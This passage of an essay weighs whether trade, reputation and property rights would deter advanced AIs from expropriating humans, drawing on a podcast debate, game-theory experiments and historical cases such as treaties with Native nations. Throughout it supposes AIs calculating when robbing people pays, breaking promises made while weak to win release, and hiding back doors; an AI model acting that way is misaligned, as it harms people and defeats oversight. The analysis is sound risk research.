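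Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, think Bolshevik policy, including widespread confiscation, probably did more than the civil war to start Russia's economic collapse. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowing by a fifth in provinces that saw fighting and by 12% in provinces that saw none. The economy didn't revive when the fighting stopped, because peasants had no reason to grow a surplus for the state to take.

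Most of these victims were producers, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to rentiers. A state that takes a farmer's grain also loses the grain the farmer would have grown next year. Rentiers don't produce anything themselves, so AIs that took their shares would lose only what other AIs stopped producing for fear of being expropriated too.

The seizure of the aristocracy's estates is a closer parallel. Peasant communities ended up with much of that land instead of taking fright at the seizures. Harrison and Markevich write that this gained the Bolsheviks some peasant loyalty. By the early summer of 1918, the state was seizing the peasants' grain. Assadi could fairly say that the peasants should have seen this coming, but his argument works only if AIs foresee that they could be next and refuse a share of the seized property.

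### Three grades of AI

To show why AIs would be more careful, Assadi described on AXRP an economy with people and three grades of AI. People are the least capable, followed by the A, B and C AIs in ascending order. If the C AIs robbed people, the A AIs would notice that they were now at the bottom.

Filan replied that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. The A AIs still do useful work and people don't, so the A AIs could support the robbery and feel safe. Assadi answered that newer models would eventually make the A AIs obsolete too. They would then own property and produce nothing, as people do now, and the rule they had helped to set would apply to them. He compared this to a rule that those who don't work shall not eat, which would harm anyone who supported it and later retired.

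How much this restrains an A AI depends on when it expects to become obsolete. Suppose it owns property worth 1,000, would get 50 from robbing people, and would raise its own chance of losing everything later by ten percentage points if it joined in. The expected loss is 100, so it should refuse. But if it expects to stay useful for another 100 rounds, then at δ = 0.99 that loss is worth about 37 today, which is less than the 50 it would gain, so it should join in. Assadi's argument holds again if the AI's property grows by 1% a round in the meantime, because the growth almost exactly offsets the discounting.

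Assadi also considered whether AIs might never become obsolete because engineers could keep upgrading them, and asked why engineers couldn't upgrade people too. Filan thought that would be harder, since developers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain. Filan also suggested that AI progress might eventually reach a limit, leaving some AIs that nothing could surpass. Assadi answered that changing fashions could still make such an AI obsolete, just as the best maker of one popular toy might be no good at making the next.

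Even AIs that will never become obsolete might avoid robbing people if doing so would alarm AIs that will. In an example Filan gave on AXRP, top AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi thought that if the top AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or at least demand higher pay. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 a round and demand 10% more because they fear being robbed later. Robbing people then costs the top AIs 4 a round, which is worthwhile only if people's property yields more than that, so in this example people are safer when they own less.

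Filan pointed out that the top AIs could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy their own data centers first. He added that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work, so whoever wiped them out would have to build more. Filan thought owners might make valuable computers much harder to destroy, and Assadi agreed that this was an open question.

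The argument fails if one AI can do without all the others. Assadi accepts this, and gives a 5–10% chance to the kind of rapid self-improvement that could produce such an AI. The argument also fails if AIs become so good at coordinating that they don't need property rights among themselves. Assadi thinks a difference in skill alone wouldn't be enough, since Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach and still doesn't rob him. But courts that Amazon can't overrule protect the ice cream seller.

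AIs might also settle on a rule that protects every AI and no people. Assadi thinks this would be less likely if AIs had rights, because AIs without rights would share a grievance against people. He told the AXRP podcast that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement would still be about 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

### What third-party punishment requires

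In Assadi's economy, AIs punish each other for robbing people. Such third-party punishment works only if other AIs find out about the robbery, take it as a sign of how they will be treated, and gain by punishing it.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) describes a group that met all these conditions. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could easily pocket the proceeds. Greif argued that agents stayed honest because the traders had an understanding that none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. When an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement around 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

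The traders wrote to each other constantly, so news of cheating spread. Many of them both hired agents and worked as agents, so an agent who stole from one of them was a threat to all. Each trader also had a selfish reason to shun a cheat, because an agent whom nobody else would hire had little future income to lose, and an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* and argue that the traders relied much more on courts.

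People who only own property would be outsiders to a group like this. The understanding protected its members. They had reason to care about a theft from another merchant because they also sent goods abroad. An AI that never expects to be in people's position has less reason to care about a theft from them.

A community can sometimes enforce honesty even when its members know only what happened in their own deals. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori studied such a community, in which players meet a new partner every round. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, their victims do the same, and eventually nobody cooperates. A patient player stays honest to avoid setting this off. But the cheating spreads through its victims, and a person with nothing to sell has no cooperation to withdraw, so it would stop with them.

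Kandori also gave each player a label showing whether that player had recently broken the community's rules, including the rule to punish rule-breakers. Labels can support honesty in many more situations, and they give third parties a reason to punish even when they lose something by doing so. Labels could protect humans too, but only if the rules forbade cheating them, and AIs might write the rules.

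### The price of losing partners

Suppose an AI could take 5,000 from people, and its future dealings with other AIs are worth 20,000 to it. Let p be the chance that those partners leave if it robs people. Leaving people alone is the better choice when

p × 20,000 ≥ 5,000, or p ≥ 25%.

That is harder to reach than it may seem, because the partners leave only if three conditions all hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they find out about the robbery, a 50% chance that they then take it as a warning, and a 60% chance that, if they do, they gain by leaving. Then p is 24%, which is too low to deter the AI from robbing people.

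The AI might also be able to replace most of its partners. If it would then lose only 4,000 when they left, it would rob people even if the partners were certain to leave. Or it could offer the partners a share of the 5,000, much as the peasants got a share of the estates.

Petty cheating is much easier to deter than robbery. If an AI could gain only 5 by overcharging a customer, a one-in-4,000 chance of losing all its partners would be enough to stop it. Other AIs would be less likely to leave over an overcharge than over a robbery, but the chance needed to deter an overcharge is a thousand times lower. Third-party punishment might therefore keep AIs honest in small sales long after it had stopped protecting people's property.

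On AXRP, Filan described how the protection could fail. Each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of expropriating people even though it would be a mistake, and once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one does it. Assadi agreed that this was concerning but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system.

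### Separate reputations

Partners might well find out about a robbery and still not take it as a warning. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a state has many reputations. When it breaks an agreement, other states have reason to trust it less only on agreements that face similar pressures and that it values no more than the broken one. A government that breaks a minor fishing treaty, for example, hasn't shown that it would abandon its main military alliance.

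If AIs reason in the same way, people's protection weakens as their work loses value. An agreement with people would be among the least valuable an AI has, so breaking it would be weak evidence of how the AI treats partners it needs. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* makes a similar point about the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans. Concern for their reputation evidently didn't stop them, and their reputation was already imperfect.

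A partner that expects to become weak has more reason to pay attention. An A AI would want to know how the C AIs treat those who are no longer useful, and their treatment of people might be its only evidence. But if every AI already assumes that the others would rob anyone useless, seeing people robbed won't change what they believe.

On AXRP, Filan pointed out that people kill pigs, undeterred by the thought that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs, whereas AIs would know that more capable AIs were coming.

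A common legal system could link an AI's separate reputations. If the same law protected an AI's data center and a person's house, an attack on the house would cast doubt on the law that protected the data center. This is a good reason to bring AIs into existing property law early, as Assadi suggests. The reason is weaker if AIs can amend the law to exclude people, because the amendment could leave their own property as secure as before.

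### AIs that can inspect each other

AIs might not need to judge each other by past conduct. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe programs that play a one-round prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. PrudentBot also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it exploits some that would cooperate even if it didn't.

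Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligences could make binding deals with each other, but that people couldn't take part because they can't read an AI's mind well enough. This also weakens Assadi's argument, although they don't draw that conclusion. AIs that can check each other's intentions directly don't need to know how each has treated people. In the example above, suppose the partners are reassured by what they find when they inspect the AI, and the chance of their leaving falls from 30% to 10%. The expected loss from robbing people then falls from 6,000 to 2,000, which is less than the prize.

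Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to inspect each other this well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could instead jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. If these problems persist, AIs will still have to predict each other's behavior partly from past behavior, including how they treated people.

Perfect inspection wouldn't always help a C AI. If it planned to rob A AIs once they became obsolete, the A AIs would see this and could refuse to deal with it. But the A AIs could settle for a commitment to spare obsolete AIs, and they would have no reason to insist that the commitment also cover humans.

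### Honesty for its own sake

An AI that valued honesty for its own sake would deal honestly even if nobody could punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs are unlikely to have this value, because they see human honor as an accident of evolution. In their account, the benefits of a good reputation come late, and it was hard for natural selection to produce genes that made people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily, so people sometimes keep promises that bring them no benefit.

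Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to give AIs a preference for keeping promises, as evolution did for people, because the two processes work differently. If an AI did acquire some such preference, they expect that a mature AI would satisfy it in a strange way that does people no good. They compare this to ice cream, which satisfies tastes that evolved to help people survive and reproduce but does little for either.

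However, AIs might learn a similar shortcut in training, because "don't lie" may be easier to learn than "lie only when nobody will find out." Developers can also reward honesty directly, including in tests where lying would have given the AI an advantage, and they can train on a vast amount of human writing about keeping one's word. How well this works depends on how many lies they catch. If they unknowingly reward successful lies, they teach the AI to lie when nobody will find out.

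Some developers want their models to be honest whether or not honesty is useful. In the constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with a white lie. Anthropic wanted this to hold whatever Claude concluded about the value of honesty in a particular case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to mislead users by default, and doesn't let businesses that build on the models override this. Only tests can show how far the models meet these aims.

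Even if training makes today's AIs honest, that honesty might not last as AIs become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Assadi told AXRP that he expected the first AIs to be quite easy to align but their successors' values to drift, which is one reason he wants property rights as a second line of defense. If each generation of AIs had a 95% chance of passing its honesty on to the next, honesty would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. An honest AI would have a reason to make its successors honest too, and could improve those odds if people let it help train them.

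### Promises an AI makes while it is weak

People might try to get a promise from an AI while they still have power over it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lab that has two months before a reckless rival builds a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the lab's own AI. The lab's AI would gladly promise people a good future in return for its freedom, but once it was in control, it would have no practical reason to keep its word. And if the lab was desperate enough to release any AI that made the promise, being the kind of AI that keeps promises wouldn't have improved its chances of release.

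They compare the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying makes sense only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. Salesmen who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones. A buyer who could tell the difference would give them a reason to sell working cars.

Better tools for examining AIs could therefore make them more honest, as well as help people choose which ones to trust. Filan noted on AXRP that researchers can already study an AI's artificial neurons better than a person's real ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would need to know not only whether the AI sincerely means to keep its promise, but also how it would decide after becoming far more capable, which looks much harder to work out.

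### Adding the motives together

An AI could have several weak reasons to leave people's property alone. Let T be the value of its remaining trade with people and H the most it would give up to keep faith with them. With partners worth 20,000 and a prize of 5,000, it leaves people alone when

20,000p + T + H ≥ 5,000.

If p is 15% and T is 500, then H must be at least 1,500. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its wealth to stay honest with people would meet this condition once its wealth reached 1.5 million. So if AIs grow much richer while people's property stays about the same, even a slight preference for honesty could be enough to protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to give up even a small amount to keep a promise to people. If they are right, H is zero however rich the AI becomes, and p would have to be at least 22.5%.

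## Experiments and market records on people whose future business shrinks

Nobody can yet measure how an AI would weigh future trade with people against an immediate gain, but it is easier to study how people make that choice. Economists have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and some have examined the records of real traders whose future business was growing, shrinking or about to end.

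Laboratory researchers can change the length of a game and keep everything else the same, but the stakes are small. Students in one of the experiments below earned $12 to $35 for about an hour and a half. Market records cover people's livelihoods, so the stakes are real, but many things change at once. In both kinds of study, cheaters can take only a little. A student gains a few points, and an eBay seller gains the price of one item. These studies can therefore test whether people cheat more when they have less future business to lose, but they are a poor guide to whether people would seize everything the other side owns if they could.

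### The chance of another round

An experiment can't go on forever, so researchers usually let a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. If the chance of another round is 75%, δ is 0.75. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, some of which also included single-round games. Altogether, 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Each person played a series of games, usually with a new partner each time. Cooperating in these games corresponds to dealing honestly in the monthly sale.

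People needed practice before the length of the game made much difference to them. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had each subject play only one game at each δ. Cooperation rose from 19% to just 36% as the chance of another round went from about 10% to about 90%. Using the later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

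| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperated about half the time, however likely they were to meet again. By the fifteenth game, people who would probably meet again were four times as likely to cooperate as people who probably wouldn't.

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* also compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length. People cooperated more when the ending was random, even though both kinds lasted equally long on average. So they were responding to the uncertain ending as well as to the number of rounds.

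Two experiments described by Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that kindness is unlikely to be the main reason people cooperate in repeated games. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let people choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. People cooperated less in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew that their partner was cooperating. Anna Dreber and colleagues measured generosity by having people divide money with a stranger who had no say. Generous people were no more cooperative than others in repeated games where self-interest could support cooperation, though they were more cooperative in games where it couldn't.

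That second result suggests that goodwill matters mainly once future business is too small to keep people honest. An AI without goodwill would then have nothing left to keep it honest.

### How much trust honesty requires

The folk theorem gives the conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium, but many people cheat even when those conditions are met. In the first round of the fifteenth game, 53% of people cooperated when δ, the probability of another round, was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 17% when δ was too low.

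One reason is that nobody knows what a new partner will do. Suppose that in the monthly sale, with δ = 0.9, the other side either follows the grim trigger strategy or always cheats. Let p be the chance that it follows grim trigger. Playing grim trigger yourself brings 30 against that partner and 9 against a cheat. Cheating from the start brings 14 and 10. Honesty is the better bet when

30p + 9(1−p) ≥ 14p + 10(1−p),

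so p must be at least 1/17, or about 6%. A little trust is enough because honest trade is worth so much. If the payoff from honest trade falls from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, p must be at least 14%. At 1.5 it must be at least 50%, and at 1.4 honesty pays only if the other side is certain to be honest too.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this minimum level of trust helps explain how often people cooperate. In the first round of the fifteenth game, 63% of people cooperated when the minimum was 50% or less, compared with 20% when it was higher. Above 50%, cooperation was about as rare as in games with a single round, even when it was an equilibrium.

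In the monthly sale, honest trade would probably break down when the payoff fell to about 1.5, somewhat before it becomes impossible in theory. The breakdown might come suddenly, because the minimum level of trust barely rises at first and then rises sharply.

Cooperation also depends on how much a person loses by being cheated. With δ at 0.875, 86% of people cooperated in one version of the game. Only about a third did in another version, where the temptation to cheat was somewhat greater and the loss from being cheated was about ten times as large. Keeping bargains with an AI small would therefore also reduce how much people need to trust it.

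Trust also depends on past partners. People were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their last partner had begun that way, even though the new game was usually with somebody else. They were six points more likely to do so if their last game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. A few bad experiences could therefore make people cheat partners who had never harmed them.

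### When everyone can see the last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they will cheat from the first round. People don't play this way at first, but they move toward it.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each. Each player got 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both cheated. In the easy version, someone who cheated a cooperative partner got 63 and the partner got 22. In the difficult version, the cheat got 87 and the partner 5. The table shows how people played from the sixteenth game on, and the minimum trust needed to start by cooperating, again assuming that a partner either follows grim trigger or always cheats.

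| Version | Minimum trust | Cooperate in first round | Cooperate in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Almost everyone cheated in the last round, even when the game had begun well. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first half of the session to 88% in the second, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Excluding games in which someone cheated in the first round, the most common round for cheating to begin moved one round earlier with every ten games played.

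The two middle rows suggest that people cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain, and not simply because it's harder to reason backward from round eight than from round four. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the long difficult game and the short easy one required the same trust, and first-round cooperation in the two didn't differ significantly. If cooperation depends on how much people have to gain, putting off the end of trade with AIs would do less good when each remaining year of trade was worth little.

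Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict one another. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds each, and found that the round in which players planned to start cheating fell from about 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller found that the first betrayal came later as people gained experience.

To find out why, Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice, most of them learned to cooperate up to some round and then cheat for the rest of the game, which reduced cheating in the early rounds. They also learned to cheat just before their partners did, which made cooperation collapse earlier. Whether cheating started later or earlier overall depended on which lesson they learned faster.

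The second lesson can take a very long time to learn. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after much practice. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

Some people never learn to cheat first, or don't want to. In an online experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. At first, players began betraying each other earlier in the games, but play had mostly settled down by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never cheated first, even when waiting for others to cheat cost them a significant amount.

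Human honesty near a known end therefore depends partly on slow learners and partly on people who refuse to cheat first. An advanced AI might not learn slowly, since it could immediately reason backward from the last round or simulate thousands of games before the first real one. Its values would determine whether it refused to cheat first.

### Stakes that fall

Few experiments lower the stakes from round to round. Most of these use falling payoffs, like a random ending, to make later rounds matter less. In 1993, Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted used both and found that people cooperated more when payoffs shrank more slowly, though the difference wasn't large.

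In theory, a 25% fall in all payoffs should have the same effect as a 25% chance that the game ends. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested this with 192 students in four groups. In one group, payoffs stayed the same and every round had a 75% chance of leading to another. In a second group, four rounds were certain to take place, and payoffs fell by 25% each round. After that, payoffs stopped falling and each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both groups at any discount factor δ above 0.29.

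In the first round, 75% of choices were cooperative when payoffs were constant but only 53% when they fell. Falling stakes made people more suspicious at the start than an equivalent risk that the game would end. But cooperation later held up better in the group with falling payoffs, where about as many people cooperated in rounds four and five as in round one. The games with falling payoffs also lasted longer, seven rounds on average instead of four, so it is unclear whether people were responding to the decline or to the length.

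A third group tested something close to Benoît and Krishna's idea that a threat to be carried out after the last sale can keep that sale honest. After four rounds with falling payoffs, each player in a pair made one final choice. Each got about 51 points if both chose the better option and about 25 if both chose the worse one. Cheating in the fourth round gained a player only 3.4 points, so a threat to choose the worse option afterwards would have been more than enough to deter it.

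The students didn't use the threat. Cooperation dropped sharply over the four rounds, and then most people chose the better option anyway. By the last few games, their final choice hardly depended on how their partner had behaved. In games with a random ending, players were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both had cooperated in round one than if their partner had cheated them then. In the third group, the difference was three points.

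The victims' reluctance to punish is understandable, because choosing the worse option would have lost them points too. Perhaps a threat that both sides had agreed on beforehand would have worked better. But people who hope to use some shared decision to keep an AI honest after trade ends might not carry out the punishment when the time comes.

By contrast, *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets* (Abbink and Brandts, 2005) reports an experiment in which pairs of sellers competing on price colluded significantly more when demand was shrinking than when it was growing. Demand grew at a constant rate in one version and shrank along the same path in reverse in the other. Theory predicts that sellers will find it easier to keep prices high together in a growing market, because they have more future profit to lose by undercutting each other. Abbink and Brandts suggest that seeing their opportunities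 disappear made sellers more disciplined about not wasting those that were left.

Sellers who collude deal honestly only with each other, and their customers pay higher prices. The reward for undercutting also shrank with the market, as the reward for cheating does in the shrinking monthly sale. None of these experiments tested the more dangerous case, in which trade loses its value but the reward for ending it stays the same.

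### Partners who can walk away

Players in most of these experiments couldn't choose their partners. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) let traders choose theirs, and found that people traded very differently depending on whether contracts could be enforced.

When no third party enforced contracts, traders mostly made private offers to particular partners and split the gains equally. They ended the relationship if they got poor quality, and this threat did a lot to keep quality high. The most successful relationships were generous from the start. When a third party enforced contracts, most traders made public offers, dealt with a partner once and didn't care who it was.

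This supports Salib's view that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, while enforcement lets strangers trade. The equal split also gave both sides something to lose by cheating. People who rely on an AI's self-interest may therefore have to let it keep a good share of the gains, even if they could bargain for more themselves.

The threat to leave might not deter a cheat who could easily find someone else to deal with. Brown, Falk and Fehr tested this in a later experiment, *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2012), with more jobs than workers, so workers could slack off and still find another employer. Long relationships became less common, but employers kept effort high by paying reliable workers more than the going wage. Competition for workers therefore needn't ruin informal agreements, provided employers can afford to make staying worthwhile.

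### eBay sellers before they leave

Online marketplaces are one of the few places where outsiders can follow thousands of small trades between strangers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reconstructed the histories of a panel of eBay sellers from buyers' ratings.

Sellers' weekly sales grew by about 5% on average before their first negative rating and shrank by about 8% after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with a clean record would end up with nearly four times the sales of one who had just received a first negative rating. A dissatisfied buyer could therefore do much more damage by leaving a rating than by never coming back, which is the purpose of third-party punishment.

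After a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived about 25% faster than the first had and did much less harm to sales. This is consistent with sellers taking less care once they had less reputation to protect. Sellers with poor ratings were also more likely to leave eBay, and shortly before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

The last finding is the closest this evidence comes to showing how traders behave when they know the end is near. It fits the theory, since a seller who is about to close an account has little reason to ship orders promptly. But illness or money trouble might make a seller's service worse and then drive the seller out of business, or a seller might give up because of bad ratings. Ratings also don't distinguish deliberate cheating from carelessness. The records show that service gets worse toward the end, but they are weaker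 evidence of why.

### Kenyan roses in a crisis

A sudden outside shock can help separate cause from effect. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, violence in parts of the country kept many workers away from exporters' rose farms. Exporters in those areas couldn't fill all their orders, so they had to choose which foreign buyers to disappoint.

Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria studied those decisions in *The Value of Relationships* (2015). Exporters sold many of their roses to regular buyers under informal agreements that courts were unlikely to enforce, and they could also sell at auction. When auction prices rose above the agreed price, an exporter could make a quick profit by breaking the agreement. An exporter that kept delivering to its regular buyer must have valued the relationship at least as much as the profit it gave up. By this measure, older relationships were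 worth more.

During the violence, exporters were most reliable toward buyers they had known for a moderate length of time, and less reliable toward both newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what buyers still had to learn about the exporter. A new relationship wasn't yet worth much. With buyers they had known for a moderate time, exporters had a lot to gain, and these buyers were still unsure of them, so delivering in a crisis could improve the buyers' opinion. Longstanding buyers had already made up their minds, and a missed delivery during well-known violence was unlikely to change them.

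This is better evidence of cause and effect than the eBay ratings, because the violence affected some exporters and spared others. But it covers only one industry in one crisis, and the violence only interrupted the exporters' business, since they expected to go on selling roses afterwards. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a more valuable relationship always leads to better conduct. An AI that people already trusted completely might make less effort for them than one that was still earning their trust.

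### Competition among Rwandan coffee mills

The experiment with more jobs than workers suggested that informal agreements could survive competition. *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2021) reports a less encouraging result from a real market.

Rwandan farmers sell coffee cherries to nearby mills. A mill may lend a farmer money before the harvest, and a farmer may deliver cherries and wait for part of the payment. Each has to trust the other, because courts are of little help. If a second mill opens nearby, a farmer who has borrowed from the first can sell the harvest to the second and leave the loan unpaid.

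Mills may open where farming is already good, so just comparing crowded areas with quiet ones would be misleading. Macchiavello and Morjaria instead used an engineering model of where mills could best be built. They compared mills whose own surroundings were equally suitable but whose wider neighborhoods had more or less room for competitors. Mills that faced more competition had fewer informal agreements with farmers and performed worse. An additional mill also reduced the total amount of coffee farmers sold to mills and left farmers worse off, even though they had more buyers to choose from.

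Competition did damage both by giving farmers other buyers, which made it more tempting to break an agreement, and by cutting the mills' profits, which gave mills less reason to keep their own side. Employers in the laboratory had been able to pay more to keep good workers, but the mills, with lower profits, may not have been able to do the same with farmers.

In the monthly sale, honesty is harder to sustain when a trader has a better alternative partner. A trader who would get 1 a round after trade breaks down will stay honest if δ is at least 0.5. If the trader could get 2 a round from somebody else, δ must be at least 0.67, and at 2.9 it must be at least 0.95. Trade with the original partner is worth the same in all three cases. An AI could therefore lose its reason to deal honestly with people while their work was still useful to it, because it had found other partners who were nearly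 as good.

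## Trade and treaties between groups of unequal power

A Rwandan farmer who breaks an agreement with a coffee mill gains one season's loan. In other historical cases, one group could take another's land, or everything it had. The stronger group had often traded with the weaker one for years, and had sometimes signed treaties with it.

### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

In 1994, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain why white settlers in North America sometimes negotiated with Native nations over land and sometimes fought them. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, their model says the choice depends on how much people stand to lose by fighting compared with negotiating. When they stand to lose less by fighting, more disputes turn violent.

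According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney counted many treaties and few battles from the founding of the United States until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change about a decade later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

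One reason for the change was the standing army that the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers, who can either buy it for 60 or take it in a war that costs 150. If they pay for the war themselves, they gain 40 by buying and lose 50 by fighting. If distant taxpayers cover 90% of the cost, the settlers gain 85 by fighting, even though the war costs more than the land is worth.

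*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) cites an estimate that the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s cost the federal government the equivalent of 3% of American GDP in 1830. An AI that fought with its own resources would bear such costs itself, which would give it a reason for restraint that the settlers lacked.

A count of treaties may make relations look more voluntary than they were, since a nation that sold its land because an army was nearby would still count as having traded. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) argues that American dealings with Native peoples were mostly coercive even when they stopped short of war.

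### Harsher terms

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used software to compare almost 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911 by the short strings of characters they shared. Unlike a simple word count, this method keeps some information about word order, which is needed to distinguish a treaty in which the government pays a tribe from one in which the tribe pays the government. Spirling then placed the treaties on a scale from mild to harsh, according to what they required of the tribes.

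Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, dates the important change in the treaties to the 1820s, when the United States had become strong enough to demand more. Historians had suggested that the turning point might be 1871, because Congress stopped making formal treaties that year, though it promised to honor the roughly 368 already ratified (*1871*, American Indian magazine). Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, also concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for Native land.

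Spirling measured what the treaties required, not whether the government kept them. A stronger party could bargain hard without cheating, keep every treaty it signed, and still leave the weaker one with less each time they negotiated.

The government also broke treaties. The Cherokees had taken up commercial farming and written a constitution, and treaties guaranteed their land. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the land away without the nation's consent, and three years later the army forced out most of those who remained. Assadi told AXRP that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave nations farther west a reason to fight instead of making deals. He thought Thomas Jefferson's earlier approach made more economic sense. Under it, Native nations would have given up most of their land in return for tools and training in modern farming, which he called a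 "semi-coerced sale".

Some evidence suggests that breaking treaties had consequences for the side that broke them. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and other nations had formed an alliance by 1786, after settlers kept moving onto land that treaties had promised to tribes. Yet the United States went on making treaties for 30 years after it removed the Cherokees. Other nations may have trusted it less, but many had no better option. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* compares the Europeans who broke treaties to players in the last round of a game, because the people they betrayed could no longer retaliate. Nations lost the power to retaliate at different times, so the government could betray one while still bargaining with others.

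### When skins and furs lost their value

The Choctaws, in what is now Mississippi, paid for guns and cloth with deerskins. In *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), the historian Richard White describes how they overhunted the deer and fell into debt. Jefferson wrote in an 1803 letter that he hoped influential Native people would borrow more than they could repay at government trading posts, because they would then be willing to give up land. In 1805 the Choctaws ceded about four million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went to their creditors.

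The Americans kept dealing with the Choctaws after the deerskins ran out, but they bought land instead. Salib and Goldstein's warning about selling resources applies here because a people can sell its land only once.

The decline of this trade is hard to separate from the growth of American military power because they happened at around the same time. Silk hats replaced beaver hats mainly in the 1830s and 1840s, after treaty terms had started to get worse, so falling demand for beaver can't have started that change. But the deerskin trade had declined earlier, and that may have contributed.

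The Canadian prairies are a somewhat clearer case. By about 1879 the bison were nearly gone, and with them the meat and hides that the Cree and their neighbors had sold to fur traders. An 1876 treaty had promised the Cree help in a famine. In *Clearing the Plains* (2013), the historian James Daschuk argues that the government withheld food to force hungry people onto reserves and make way for a railway. Canada had only a few hundred mounted police in the region, so a military buildup doesn't explain its conduct. But the loss of the bison also left people too hungry to resist, so they lost their trade and their power together, as people in general might through automation.

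### A century of peace in Acadia

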